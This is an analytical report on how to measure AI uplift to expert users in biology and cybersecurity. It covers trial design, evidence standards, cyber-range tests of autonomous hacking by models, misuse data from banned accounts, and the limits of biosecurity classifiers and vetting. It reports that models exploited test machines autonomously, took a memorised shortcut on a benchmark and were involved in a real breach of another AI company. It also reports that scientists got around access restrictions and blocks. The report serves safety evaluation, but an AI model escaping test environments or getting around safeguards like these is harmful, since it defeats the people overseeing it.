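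The appeal is mostly arithmetic, which a harmless task can illustrate. Suppose translators need 20 hours on average for a long manual, with a standard deviation of 4 hours, and a model saves them 2 hours, or half a standard deviation. A trial with two separate groups needs about 126 translators to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that saving at the 5 per cent significance level. A crossover trial needs:

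*people needed in two groups × (1 − correlation between a person's two times) ÷ 2*

If slow translators tend to be slow both times, with a correlation of 0.7 between the two times, the trial needs 126 × (1 − 0.7) ÷ 2, or about 19 people. A correction for small samples raises that to about 20. Even with no correlation, the trial needs only 63 people, because each person supplies two results.

Each translator spends twice as long, but 20 people translating two manuals each is still far less work than 126 people translating one each. Some people think ordinary random assignment would be enough if researchers could find about 100 experts. In the translation example, a trial of that size would have roughly a 70 per cent chance of detecting the saving.

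The main weakness of a crossover trial is that someone who uses the model first may learn a technique from it and keep using it afterwards. Suppose the model saves translators two hours on a manual, but those who had it first also save an hour on their second manual by using what they learned. Their measured gain would be only one hour, the others' would be two, and the average would be one and a half. Drug trials can leave a gap for the first drug to wear off, but experts won't reliably forget what they have learned. If everyone instead worked without the model first, the benefit of practice would look like a benefit of the model.

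Matched tasks are also hard to write. If the two tasks are very similar, the second partly repeats the first. If they are very different, people's results on the two correlate less, and the number of people needed rises from 20 towards 63. Matching is even harder when the tests are in a neighbouring field, because two tasks that are equally unfamiliar to a virologist may not be equally unfamiliar to a microbiologist.

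Grouping participants by experience also offsets some of the reduction in sample size. Measuring uplift separately for each group takes about 20 people per group. Showing that one group gains half a standard deviation more than another takes about 38 people in each.

The same proposal would make the comparison more realistic by letting everyone use forums, email and any other tool a real attacker might have, with the model as the only difference. Experts would then work in conditions closer to their normal ones. But it would be harder to keep AI help from participants who aren't given the model, because a stranger on a forum may answer with text from a chatbot.

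### How much evidence a trial should provide

Researchers disagree about which kind of mistake is most important to avoid in a trial. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, argue that missing a real danger is worse than a false alarm. They want trials to have a 95 per cent chance of detecting the smallest effect that would matter for safety. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* puts more weight on avoiding false alarms, which could set bad precedents in a young field, and recommends a significance level of 0.5 per cent for new claims.

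| Standard | Translators in two groups | Translators in a crossover, before the small-sample correction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 per cent significance, 80 per cent chance of detection | 126 | 19 |
| 5 per cent significance, 95 per cent chance of detection | 208 | 31 |
| 0.5 per cent significance, 80 per cent chance of detection | 214 | 32 |

The two recommendations cost almost the same to follow but differ on borderline results. An uplift result with a P value of 0.03 would be significant under Vaccaro and colleagues' standard but only suggestive under the other. The first standard seems better for decisions about safeguards, because a developer can relax safeguards after a false alarm but can't undo an attack.

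Vaccaro and colleagues also object to treating "no significant difference" as evidence of safety. They propose that a developer state in advance the largest effect it considers harmless, then show that the true effect is probably smaller. If a saving of up to an hour is harmless, a trial whose confidence interval runs from 3 hours lost to 5 hours saved does not show that the model is safe. Few existing expert trials are large enough to pass such a test.

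Their main measure of uplift, the score with the model divided by the score without it, suits experts less well. They give a fivefold gain as an example of an effect that a trial should be able to detect. A novice who goes from 5 marks out of 100 to 25 reaches that, but an expert who starts at 50 can at most double their score. A trial built to detect fivefold gains could therefore miss any uplift to experts.

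They also recommend that every study test the model alone, as well as people with and without it. Testing the model alone costs little compared with recruiting experts, and would show whether the experts added anything to the model's answers or just passed them on.

The Los Alamos pilot study, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, takes a more descriptive approach. It treats statistical power as less important than close observation of how people, models and equipment interact, though it still describes larger studies as preferable because they are more likely to catch the interactions that matter. This approach would suit studies of experts, who are few and may each gain in a different way. But a developer can't learn how large the average gain is from a detailed description of ten experts.

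Both papers propose ways to avoid repeating a slow trial for every new model. The pilot study recommends using large human studies to build benchmarks that evaluators can run cheaply. Vaccaro and colleagues would fit a statistical model that predicts uplift from benchmark scores, and save human trials for spot checks and for cases where the prediction exceeds a set limit. But there is very little data to fit this statistical model to. Their table of public studies has nine entries, which differ in task, scoring and participants, and a prediction for experts would have to rest on even fewer.

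### Warning levels between thresholds

Developers already add safeguards before a model clearly reaches a threshold, but outsiders can't tell beforehand what evidence would make them do so. One proposal would keep CB-1 and CB-2 and add warning levels between them, based on data that developers can collect, such as how long people take to complete a task with the model and how much human correction its work needs. The developer would commit in advance to adding more safeguards when results reach a warning level.

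The burden of proof is uneven. To conclude that a model can replace a rare specialist in weapons work, a developer needs evidence about the whole process, which it can't ethically test from start to finish. It can reach the opposite conclusion by pointing to one part that remains missing or doubtful. Uncertainty therefore favours concluding that the threshold has not been crossed, even when everyone is acting in good faith. If a warning level covered only part of the work, partial evidence would be enough to require action.

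A law firm could use a similar rule for software that drafts contracts. Once senior lawyers have to correct fewer than one clause in 50, the firm might require a partner's approval for wider use. The firm can count corrections without first deciding whether the software could replace a lawyer.

The proposal doesn't say where to set the levels, which is the hard part. If they are too low, every new model will trigger them and people will stop paying attention, but if they are too high, they add nothing to the existing thresholds. Microsoft's framework already has a graded scale that starts with "some assistance" to an expert, but that phrase is too vague to measure precisely.

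The measurements can also mislead. Users might make fewer corrections because the model has improved or because they have stopped noticing its mistakes. Measuring time savings requires a comparison group, which Anthropic's exercises with Mythos 5.2 lacked. Collecting better data for each model would require more trials. A detailed public list of levels might also show an attacker which parts of the work matter most, so a developer might have to keep some levels private.

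### Harmless tasks as a guide to dangerous ones

A proxy task is useful only if performance on it predicts performance on the dangerous one, and researchers disagree about how far it does.

The main argument against substitutes is that models learn from the public record, which differs between microbes associated with weapons and ordinary ones. Ackerman, Wilson and colleagues (2025) point out in *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models III* that there is generally less about laboratory work with the microbes associated with weapons, but a good deal about their history. A model's ability could therefore differ between the two groups, and evaluators can't assume that it will be worse with the dangerous ones. For this reason, Ackerman, Wilson and colleagues name real agents in their benchmark. It comes without an answer key, which they say lowers the risk of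 publishing it.

That solution works for written questions, because nobody carries out the answers, but not for a laboratory trial, where using the real thing would be indefensible. Many of the specialists interviewed for *STREAM (ChemBio)* also found purely written tasks "highly dubious" as stand-ins for a realistic threat. They said that a good proxy task is hard to build and that its quality is hard to judge. Several recommended trying a task on a few people before paying for a full trial.

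Vaccaro and colleagues think researchers could measure how good a proxy is. They would give every task a set of scores, 18 in their example, for features such as its complexity and the knowledge and resources it requires. A formula would use these scores to measure how similar two tasks are. Researchers would then check whether uplift on one task predicts uplift on similar tasks. A proxy would pass if it explained more than a quarter of the variation in performance on those tasks.

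The paper's worked example gives a proxy an 88 per cent chance of being valid, but this figure deserves little weight. The inputs are made up for illustration, and with the same inputs even a proxy with zero similarity to the real task would have a 68 per cent chance. The appendix also uses a much lower threshold than the main text. A correlation of 0.25 is enough, though it would explain only about 6 per cent of the variation.

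Researchers can check a proxy's predictions only on tasks they are willing to set, so they must still extrapolate from the most worrying task they can test to the ones they can't. Testing whether a proxy predicts performance on other harmless tasks would still help, because a proxy that fails there is unlikely to predict performance on dangerous ones.

Defensive tasks, like Anthropic's crop-protection exercise, may narrow the gap. Planning a defence requires much of the same scientific knowledge as understanding the threat. But defenders can work openly, with colleagues and a normal laboratory, so the exercise leaves out the secrecy that slowed several past weapons programmes. Proxy tasks are probably more reliable for comparing two models or two groups of people than for predicting whether anyone would succeed with a weapon.

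### Larger panels and outside assessors

Some critics of Anthropic's assessments accept its conclusion on CB-2 but want it to consult more experts. In the pilot by Ackerman and colleagues, 15 specialists rated a model's answers to 942 questions. They included microbiologists with doctorates, biodefence specialists and people who knew how terrorists and states run covert operations. Each rated between 200 and 400 answers, so a typical answer got between three and six ratings. This lets researchers see how much the raters disagree, and makes one unusually strict person less likely to decide the outcome than on a panel of three.

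A larger panel is also more likely to include someone who notices something rare. If none of 30 experts gives a model the top rating, up to about 10 per cent of similar experts might still do so, compared with 26 per cent for a panel of ten. But a panel of 30 takes a lot of specialists' time, and the narrowest fields may not have 30 experts to ask. Extra raters also don't correct a mistake they all share. If experts tend to overestimate how much time a model saves them, a larger panel will still overestimate it, and more consistently.

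Letting outside assessors see a developer's unpublished evidence has a precedent outside biology. METR (2026) reviewed the section of Anthropic's February risk report on models automating research and development. It published a review and an updated version, each with an appendix on how it had done the work. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public report along the lines discussed in the update, and promised to review it again if the changes affected its opinion.

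This kind of review needs a few skilled people instead of hundreds of participants, but the reviewers can judge only what the developer has collected and agreed to show them.

### Testing by governments

Governments know things about weapons programmes that they can't publish. A government tester could use that knowledge to choose realistic tasks, recognise a dangerous answer and estimate what a foreign programme can do without AI. That estimate matters most for state programmes, because what they can do without AI is secret.

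The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation are the obvious bodies to run tests that draw on classified knowledge, since both already test advanced models. The UK institute has published some of its work, including a pre-release evaluation of OpenAI's o1. Several developers already share details of their own evaluations with national institutes, according to *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* Outsiders can't judge how much classified knowledge adds to such tests, because the parts that would show it stay secret.

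Recruitment would be slow, since participants may need security clearance. *STREAM (ChemBio)* warns that people with clearance may know far more than many attackers, which would distort a trial meant to represent novices. That knowledge could be an advantage in a trial of experts. But cleared participants may know one another and share answers, and a small pool of government scientists might not resemble the staff of a foreign programme.

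Vaccaro and colleagues propose a role for these institutes that doesn't depend on classified knowledge. Before collecting data, researchers would register their plans in a restricted-access registry held by an institute, and independent methodologists would review them. This would make it harder for a developer to choose its measure of success after seeing the data. The institutes could also collect results from different developers and look for trends. The public couldn't check any of this, so the arrangement would depend on trust in the institute and on its independence from the companies it works with.

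### Reporting standards and hazardous information

Better tests are of limited use if readers can't tell what the testers did. In Vaccaro and colleagues' table, four of the nine entries have no sample size, and only OpenAI's early trial has public data.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* is the most detailed attempt to fix this for chemical and biological evaluations. It scores reports on 28 criteria, developed in consultation with 23 experts from governments, companies, universities and civil society. A report gets a full point, half a point or nothing for each. A developer that compares a model with "experts" has to state how many there were, their field, and their education or experience. For full marks, it must also explain how it recruited and motivated them. Other criteria cover how much time staff had to interpret the results before release, whether they disagreed, and what evidence would have led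 to a higher risk rating. By meeting the last of these, a developer would answer Mowshowitz's question about what number would have put Mythos 5.2 over CB-2.

Following the standard takes developers little effort, since a few sentences are enough for many of the criteria and it includes a template. But a badly designed evaluation can get full marks if the developer describes it fully. The first version also applies only to benchmarks, which were already the best-reported type of biological evaluation. Epoch AI found that they were the only type in developers' reports whose results readers could clearly interpret. The standard's appendix offers only preliminary advice on uplift trials, such as describing participants' scientific background and any training in AI they received.

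Some people object that publishing detailed results could be dangerous. If a report shows that a model helped experts with a particular problem, an attacker learns which model to use and what to ask it. This is a bigger worry for tests of experts than for tests of novices, because the most informative finding is often the exact gap in a skilled person's knowledge that the model filled. Ackerman and colleagues withheld the name of the model they tested for this reason, since it refused few of their questions.

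The usual reply is that most of what readers need isn't hazardous. The number of experts, their fields, the time limit and the average score would help an attacker very little. For the rest, *STREAM (ChemBio)* recommends that developers black out sensitive parts of sample questions, give the full details to an independent body such as a government institute, and print a statement from that body in the report. The public then learns that someone without a stake in the release has seen the evidence, without learning the hazardous details.

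This works well for benchmarks and trial designs, but less well for the findings of expert red teaming, where a summary without the details may give little more than a conclusion. This solution also conflicts with ordinary scientific practice. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* has researchers first disclose what they did, then share their data, and then have someone verify it. If a trial's results are hazardous, the researchers may have to skip sharing the data.

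The exemption in *STREAM (ChemBio)* covers proprietary methods as well as security risks, so a developer could withhold details for commercial reasons and still get full marks if an independent body had seen them and vouched for them.

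## Why is skilled use easier to test in cybersecurity?

Skilled use is easier to test in cybersecurity because evaluators can often let the model attempt the task itself. In biology, they have to infer what a model could do in a laboratory from written plans, exam answers and harmless substitutes. Cybersecurity work takes place on computers, a program can check the result, and evaluators can build practice targets from the same software that companies use. Many professionals also do this work legally, so evaluators can compare the model's performance with theirs. Developers can therefore test expert-level ability directly, though they mostly test what a model can do alone and seldom what it adds to an expert's work.

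### Tests that a program can mark

One benchmark in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has 869 challenges. In each, a model must use a known software flaw to take control of a test machine. The machine holds a secret code generated for that attempt, and the model passes only if it retrieves the code. Graders therefore don't have to judge whether a plan looks feasible, as they did in Anthropic's planning exercises.

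Automatic marking still needs checking, so in that benchmark a second AI model confirms that the first used the intended flaw and not a shortcut. On another benchmark, GPT-6 Astra scored 100 per cent, but OpenAI suspects that the model's memory of known flaws inflated the score. In one task, the model failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then succeeded by recalling a different one. OpenAI therefore built a version using only flaws disclosed after the model's training data ended. Software makers keep disclosing new flaws, so evaluators can replace old questions fairly easily, whereas establishing the answers to new biology questions usually requires new experiments.

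Evaluators can also test a complete attack on a "cyber range", a simulated computer network. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) spent five months building its hardest range, Zero Energy, but running models on it is cheap. At the median cost per attempt, 12 attempts by OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra would cost about $2,000 in model usage, compared with $1.9 million for the Active Site laboratory trial.

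It is also easier to compare models with human experts in cybersecurity. Digital Today reports that in AISI's tests, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 took 10 minutes and 22 seconds to solve a software-analysis task that AISI thought could take a human expert about 12 hours. That would make the model about 70 times as fast, but this is only one task, and the expert's time was apparently an estimate.

Practice targets are safe only if the model stays inside the test. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI paused the training of new models for two weeks after GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model took part in a breach of the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI learned of the breach a week after it happened and has since isolated its test environments more strictly.

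### A threshold for the model alone

Under OpenAI's framework, a model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity if it can do either of two things. The first is to find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems and develop working exploits for them, without human help. The second is to devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal.

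Neither condition mentions who is using the model. OpenAI's biology thresholds, by contrast, mostly concern the people a model helps. In July 2026, OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 High in cybersecurity, below Critical, because the models could find flaws but could not carry out complete attacks on well-protected targets by themselves.

Testing a model alone still provides evidence about what people could do with it. If the model can do a whole job from a short instruction, anyone with unrestricted access to it can probably get that job done without the technical skill. They would still have to choose a target, pay for the computing and avoid being caught.

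The same test is less informative about experts. Suppose a proofreader finds 60 of the 100 errors in a book and a program finds 50. Together they find 60 if the program catches only errors the proofreader also caught, and 100 if it catches all 40 that the proofreader missed. The program scores 50 in both cases, so its score doesn't measure how much it helps the proofreader.

Experts who use AI to look for software flaws usually direct it. OpenAI notes that they suggest ideas, point the model at parts of the software they know and stop it from pursuing dead ends. A model that fails alone might succeed with that guidance. OpenAI's reported tests of GPT-6 Astra did not compare experts with and without the model, although automatic marking would make such a trial much easier to run in cybersecurity than in biology.

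### The evidence for the Critical rating

OpenAI first announced on 7 August 2026, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, that it could not rule out Critical capability in GPT-6 Astra. It released the model on 3 September as its first to reach that level in cybersecurity.

The most direct evidence came from laboratory tests on widely used software. OpenAI's experts supervised the model for safety and checked its results, but could not give it ideas or steer its research. The model found previously unknown flaws in a web browser and produced a working attack after 29 hours. The experts then realised that the test version lacked some of the released version's protections, so they asked the model to adapt its attack, which took another 12 hours. The model also succeeded against a well-protected operating system within 12 hours. OpenAI reported the flaws to the software's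 makers.

Outside testing gave less clear-cut results. The security company Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges on real software and hardware, up from 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports success rates of 63 per cent on easy challenges, 30 per cent on medium ones and 39 per cent on hard ones, so the difficulty labels may not match how difficult the challenges are for a model.

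OpenAI and Irregular used different targets, and OpenAI let the model run up to 64 assistant agents at once, which may explain why the model succeeded in OpenAI's tests but not in Irregular's. There is strong evidence that GPT-6 Astra could break into some well-protected systems alone, but weaker evidence that it could break into "many", as the first condition requires. Even when a program can verify each success, someone has to decide how many are enough to meet the condition.

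OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) followed on 17 November. The company rated both GPT-6.2 Astra and the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol as Critical in cybersecurity and High in biology and chemistry (quoted in Mowshowitz, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, 2026).

Two weeks later, AISI published tests of both Astra models on Zero Energy, a network that follows many recommended security practices and has no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models solved it without human help in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

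| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

Constantin (2026) reports these times and costs in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, along with AISI's view that the results support the Critical rating for both models. Anthropic's decisions on CB-2 have lacked this kind of outside assessment.

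The tests had important limits. AISI switched off the models' cybersecurity safeguards, so the results don't show what an ordinary customer could do. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching the network and that a set-up error gave the model a head start. Twelve successes on one network are good evidence about that network, but they don't show how many others the model could enter.

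Cybersecurity tests also become too easy quickly. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete AISI's simulation of a small, weakly defended company network, and by November GPT-6.2 Astra was solving a much harder simulation every time. Once a model always succeeds at a test, the test can still show whether its successor is faster or cheaper, but not whether the successor could defeat a stronger defence.

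### What 832 banned accounts show

Cybersecurity also has far more public data on actual misuse than biology does. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They scored each account's risk from 0 to 100 by adding up points for the threat the user posed, the model's contribution and the actual or potential impact.

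Guru and colleagues concluded that technical skill no longer separates low-risk from high-risk actors. After they removed skill from the risk score to avoid counting it twice, its correlation with the remaining score was only 0.28, which means it accounted for about 8 per cent of the variation. The number of techniques a person used predicted risk equally poorly. The highest-risk actors were more likely to use the model during a live intrusion. The researchers expect that actors will in future differ mainly in how well they can get a model to carry out a whole operation by itself.

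This is a useful warning against assuming that only experts are dangerous, but the correlation doesn't support "no longer", because a figure from one year can't show that skill mattered more before. The scoring may also weaken the correlation, since a skilled attacker who needs little from the model could get fewer points for the model's contribution. And the score measures how concerning the activity was, not how much harm it caused or whether the attack succeeded.

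The data also include only people whom Anthropic caught, and only those whose activity it could describe in enough detail. This could hide a link between skill and risk. Suppose that 50 of 100 skilled attackers are high-risk, compared with 10 of 100 unskilled ones. If 45 of the high-risk skilled attackers escape detection and everyone else is caught, the banned accounts will include 55 skilled attackers, of whom 5 are high-risk. That is 9 per cent, compared with 10 per cent of the unskilled group.

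The data could instead overrepresent sophisticated groups if investigators look harder for them. Attackers who use another company's model, or run a model on their own computers, don't appear in the data, whatever their skill.

The share of accounts with at least a medium risk score rose from 33 per cent in the first half of the year to 56 per cent in the second, though Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise. They also saw more people with low or moderate skill using models for live operations. This is evidence that such people now attempt this work, but not of how often they succeed or what they could have done without AI.

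### States and individuals

Anthropic concludes in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) that AI has "collapsed the labor and tooling gap" between state-sponsored operations and individuals. A political activist, several criminals and a state espionage operator each ran campaigns against multiple victims. Anthropic believes these campaigns would have needed many skilled people a year earlier.

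The cases suggest that AI narrows the gap between what individuals and state groups can attempt, but they don't measure that gap. Suppose AI lets an individual attack ten organisations instead of one, and a state group attack 100 instead of 20. The state group would then attack 10 times as many organisations as the individual, down from 20 times as many, but the absolute difference would grow from 19 organisations to 90. Most of the additional attacks would come from the state group.

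In one of Anthropic's cases, a group that it links to Russian espionage targeted more than 20 organisations and used AI to automate much of its work. An experienced state group evidently found a model worth using. Anthropic tries to judge uplift by the speed, scale and depth of an operation. But it has no comparison group, and it chose these cases because they were notable, so they show what is possible but provide little evidence of what is typical.

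### What carries over to biology and chemistry

Some of cybersecurity's advantages apply wherever part of the work is digital. Others disappear once someone has to make something.

| Advantage in cybersecurity | How far it applies to biology and chemistry |
| --- | --- |
| The whole task can take place on a computer | Applies to planning, design and data analysis, but not to laboratory work |
| A program can check success | Applies if someone has already measured the right answer |
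| A practice target can run the same software as the real one | Applies weakly, because a harmless substitute may behave differently |
| Professionals can attempt the same task | Applies to written tests and harmless laboratory work |
| Evaluators can repeat a test cheaply | Applies to digital tasks only |

OpenAI already uses the second of these advantages in biology. To check for Critical capability, it has models predict the results of unpublished laboratory experiments. A program can mark the predictions, and the model cannot have memorised the answers. In one test, the model predicts how changes to a well-studied human protein affect its function. GPT-6 Astra scored 0.40, below OpenAI's provisional threshold of 0.60.

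But the score is much harder to interpret. Breaking into a test machine is what evaluators worry about, while a good prediction about one protein is several steps away from a weapon. OpenAI set the threshold partly by surveying 14 outside experts, and admits that choosing it was difficult. Nobody knows how much more an expert could do with a model that scored 0.60.

Automatic marking is also less reliable when it depends on predictions. OpenAI is retiring a DNA-design test that used other AI models to judge the designs, because a model could score well by imitating their mistakes without producing a design that works in a cell. A simulated network has less of this problem because it runs real software, though a real company would also have staff who might notice the attack.

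Comparisons between models and people carry over better to biology. OpenAI had 12 scientists with doctorates answer questions about faults in laboratory procedures, and GPT-6 Astra scored above the threshold, which was the score of a scientist at the 80th percentile. Like the Virology Capabilities Test, however, this test compares written advice, which the model didn't have to carry out.

There is less evidence for chemistry. OpenAI focuses on biological tests because it considers biological threats potentially more severe. It uses the results to rate biology and chemistry together, although results in one field may not hold in the other.

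If a model could operate a laboratory, testing in biology would be more like testing in cybersecurity. Evaluators could give the model a harmless project and see whether it finished without human help, which would test the part of OpenAI's biological threshold that concerns a model working alone. Each attempt would still take as long as the experiments do, and running several at once would require more equipment, whereas AISI can copy a network as many times as it needs.

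## What does real use show about state programmes and insiders?

Records of how scientists use AI models are useful because governments keep weapons programmes secret and trials with skilled scientists have been small. Anthropic's data on malicious hackers covered hundreds of banned accounts, but its public evidence on biology consists of five cases and a short summary of a wider search. These all appear in the September 2026 threat report, which also describes hacking by criminals and spies. Anthropic knows of no other company that has published evidence of this kind.

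### Five cases and a 30-day sweep

The five cases involve working scientists who got around restrictions on using Claude in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer it. Anthropic withheld the names of the countries and institutions and does not claim that any of the scientists intended harm.

| Work | Reported link to a state | What Claude did | What the safeguards did |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A grant application for research that could make a virus more dangerous | The work was to take place at a military research institute | Later helped edit the group's research documents | Blocked the original requests |
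| Research on a virus with pandemic potential | None, though the institution seemed credible | Helped plan studies, analyse data and write up the work over several weeks | Limited the researcher to two of Anthropic's weakest models |
| A grant application for research on a different group of viruses | A state-associated laboratory | Drafted the whole application in about an hour | Did not block the work |
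| Computer design of molecules based on natural toxins, with a medical goal | A state-supported research programme | Helped build a database and a design program | Mostly did not interfere |
| Computer redesign of several toxins, largely for stated medical purposes | A national public research programme | Helped with the research and with quarterly progress reports | Mostly did not interfere |

Across these cases and the wider search, Anthropic describes help ranging from organising documents to "true research assistance and acceleration". It estimated uplift explicitly only in the second case, where it judged that Claude had given mainly clerical help with data analysis, ideas and study design. Study design is a senior scientist's job in most laboratories, so Anthropic seems to use "clerical" to mean that these weak models added little, whatever the task.

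The third case is the most likely to have involved substantial help. Claude drafted the central hypothesis, the experimental design, the statistical plan and a contingency plan for failed experiments. But Anthropic does not report whether the application was any good, whether anyone funded it, or how much of the science the user already had in mind.

None of the five cases involved Fable or Mythos, Anthropic's most capable models, so the cases are weak evidence of how much those models could help a skilled team.

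In a separate search, Anthropic looked at 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 distinct research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, and some had notable potential for both harmful and beneficial use. The physician and journalist Céline Gounder notes in *Anthropic report* (2026) that the company did not say how many had this potential.

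Anthropic concludes from this that institutions linked to hostile states are doing a significant amount of dual-use research, which has both beneficial and harmful uses, and that they want American models for it badly enough to break the rules. It does not take any of this as evidence that Claude is about to help someone carry out a biological attack.

### What usage records can measure

Usage records have some advantages over trials. The scientists chose their own tasks, worked on real projects and kept going for as long as they found the model useful. The researcher in the second case exchanged thousands of messages with Claude, far more than a participant could in a five-hour session. Evaluators also didn't have to recruit anyone or invent a harmless substitute task.

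The records are therefore good evidence of demand from scientists at state institutions, who use these models for planning, analysis and writing. But as METR's trials with software developers showed, we can't tell how much AI helps people from how strongly they prefer to use it. Some of these scientists may have wanted little more than help with paperwork.

To measure uplift, Anthropic would need to know what the same scientists would have achieved without Claude. The threat report defines uplift as how much more harm actors cause with AI than without it. That definition is workable for hacking, where investigators can at least count victims. It can't be used to measure uplift in the five biological cases, because nobody has shown that any of this research caused harm.

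Even time savings are hard to interpret. If a grant application normally takes three weeks and a model drafts it in an hour, but the experiments then take three years, the model has shortened the project by about 2 per cent. The gain could be much larger if the model's hypothesis leads the laboratory to something it would otherwise have missed, but the conversation would look the same in both cases.

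The purpose of the research is also unknown. Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, told Gounder that nobody can tell from these cases how, if at all, the work related to a weapons programme. All the pathogens were current public health threats in some part of the world, so studying them is not suspicious in itself. A military connection is not suspicious in itself either, because the American military also studies infectious diseases that could affect its troops. Koblentz would want to see the researchers' publications, their funding, their institutions' affiliations and other evidence that the country has an active weapons programme.

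Asking the scientists might not settle the question either. Anthropic points to Biopreparat, where most researchers did not know what their work was for.

Anthropic's suspicion rests on combinations of facts. In the first case, for example, the application described civilian researchers, but the work was to happen at a military institute. In the fifth, the researcher asked Claude to keep some descriptions in the progress reports vague. Such details justify an investigation, though a scientist might also be vague to keep a rival from copying an unpublished idea.

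The scientists' efforts to get around Anthropic's restrictions are weak evidence that they were working on weapons. Koblentz said that they may have wanted secrecy, which can be a sign of a weapons programme, or just the best available tools. An anonymous expert in AI and biosecurity told Gounder that the cases were "compatible with legitimate researchers" seeking the help that American and European scientists already get. In a country where Anthropic offers no service, a cancer researcher has to break the same rule as a weapons researcher, so breaking it does little to distinguish them. The 30-day search supports the expert's view, since most of the work it found was ordinary science.

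That search also lacked a comparison group. Suppose five of the 35 efforts, about 14 per cent, had notable potential for harm. If Anthropic had searched the accounts of similar institutes in friendly countries and found the same share, the result would show only that biology is dual-use everywhere. A higher share in the original search than in the comparison group would be more worrying, but it still wouldn't establish what the research was for.

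The records also don't cover what the scientists did with other developers' models. At least one group in the first case had access to a competitor's model, and Gounder notes that Anthropic did not say which one or whether that model answered. In one of the threat report's conventional weapons cases, a defence researcher in China used a separate model on an internal network alongside Claude. A government concerned about secrecy could do all its sensitive work on an internal network, and none of that work would appear in an American company's records.

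The five biological cases, like the report's hacking cases, are notable examples that Anthropic happened to detect. They may therefore make typical use look more worrying than it is and miss the most careful users.

Outsiders have this limited evidence only because Anthropic chose to look for it and publish it. Gounder reports that Tom Inglesby, director of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, gave the company credit for doing so but called it bad news that the effort was voluntary. Inglesby wants the government to review the most powerful models for severe national security risks, according to *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026).

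### Why novice safeguards fit skilled users badly

Anthropic's main biological safeguard is a classifier, a program that screens conversations and blocks dangerous ones. Anthropic says the classifier is meant to stop novices from getting information that would help them develop known weapons capable of catastrophic harm. In the last two cases, the classifier let most of the toxin work through "by design", because the researchers were studying new compounds that could become either medicines or harmful agents. Gounder's subheading, which says Anthropic "blocked five concerning chats", therefore overstates what the classifier did.

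This design made sense for older models. When Anthropic tested models from 2025, it found them well below the level needed to meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous research, so it concentrated on novices. It says it can no longer give that assurance for current models.

A novice trying to make a known weapon needs information that developers can identify in advance and train a classifier to recognise. A skilled scientist already has much of that information, and may instead want help with statistics, programming or an unfamiliar set of papers. The same help is useful to thousands of people working on vaccines. Anthropic also observes that people who openly state a wish to cause harm are often not very sophisticated. A classifier that looks for obvious danger will therefore work best against the least capable attackers.

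Making the classifier stricter would be of limited help, because so few biologists work on weapons. Suppose 100,000 biologists use a model and 20 of them have harmful aims. A classifier that flagged 90 per cent of those 20 and 5 per cent of everyone else would flag 18 dangerous people and about 5,000 harmless ones. It would probably do much worse with skilled users, since the dangerous and the harmless may ask the same questions.

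Developers have responded by basing access partly on who the user is. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with safeguards that restrict a wide range of dual-use biological research, and offers fuller access to organisations it has vetted. It now believes trusted-user programmes are the only safe way to provide the most advanced biological capabilities, and says other developers have taken similar steps.

Vetting also requires checking accounts and institutions to confirm that users are who they claim to be. Developers need to keep conversation records long enough to investigate them, because a series of requests may be suspicious even when each one looks harmless. The threat report's example is a buyer for the Russian defence industry, whose requests for price quotes and supplier searches looked mundane individually.

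Some researchers object to how much the safeguards block, but the clearest complaint in Anthropic's report comes from a compromised source, the developer of an unauthorised platform. The developer said its academic customers were sensitive to blocked requests and called Claude's refusals "over-refusal". Some of those customers were connected with the work in the first case, which Anthropic had good reason to block. We therefore can't tell from this complaint whether the classifier is too strict for an ordinary biologist. An AI developer could find out by having outside scientists review a random sample of blocked requests and judge how many were harmless.

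Legitimate research could still suffer considerably. In the example above, the classifier would flag about 280 people for every dangerous one it caught. Vetting can restore access for many of them, but it favours people at established institutions who can prove what they do. A scientist in an excluded country can't get access even by proving their work is harmless, because the company doesn't operate there. Keeping records is also a problem for researchers and companies that need to protect unpublished work.

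Account checks also don't stop a determined group for long. Anthropic banned the accounts in the first case in May 2026, worked with partners to shut down the networks behind them, and warned other AI developers, but the platform's operator was back within days.

### Insiders

Vetting is least suited to stopping insiders, because they would pass it. A biodefence scientist has a real employer, a lawful reason to handle dangerous material and a work history that explains almost any technical question. A trusted-user programme could give such a person a less restricted model than an ordinary customer gets. If the FBI was right about the 2001 anthrax letters, the attacker worked at the kind of institute that a developer might want to include in such a programme.

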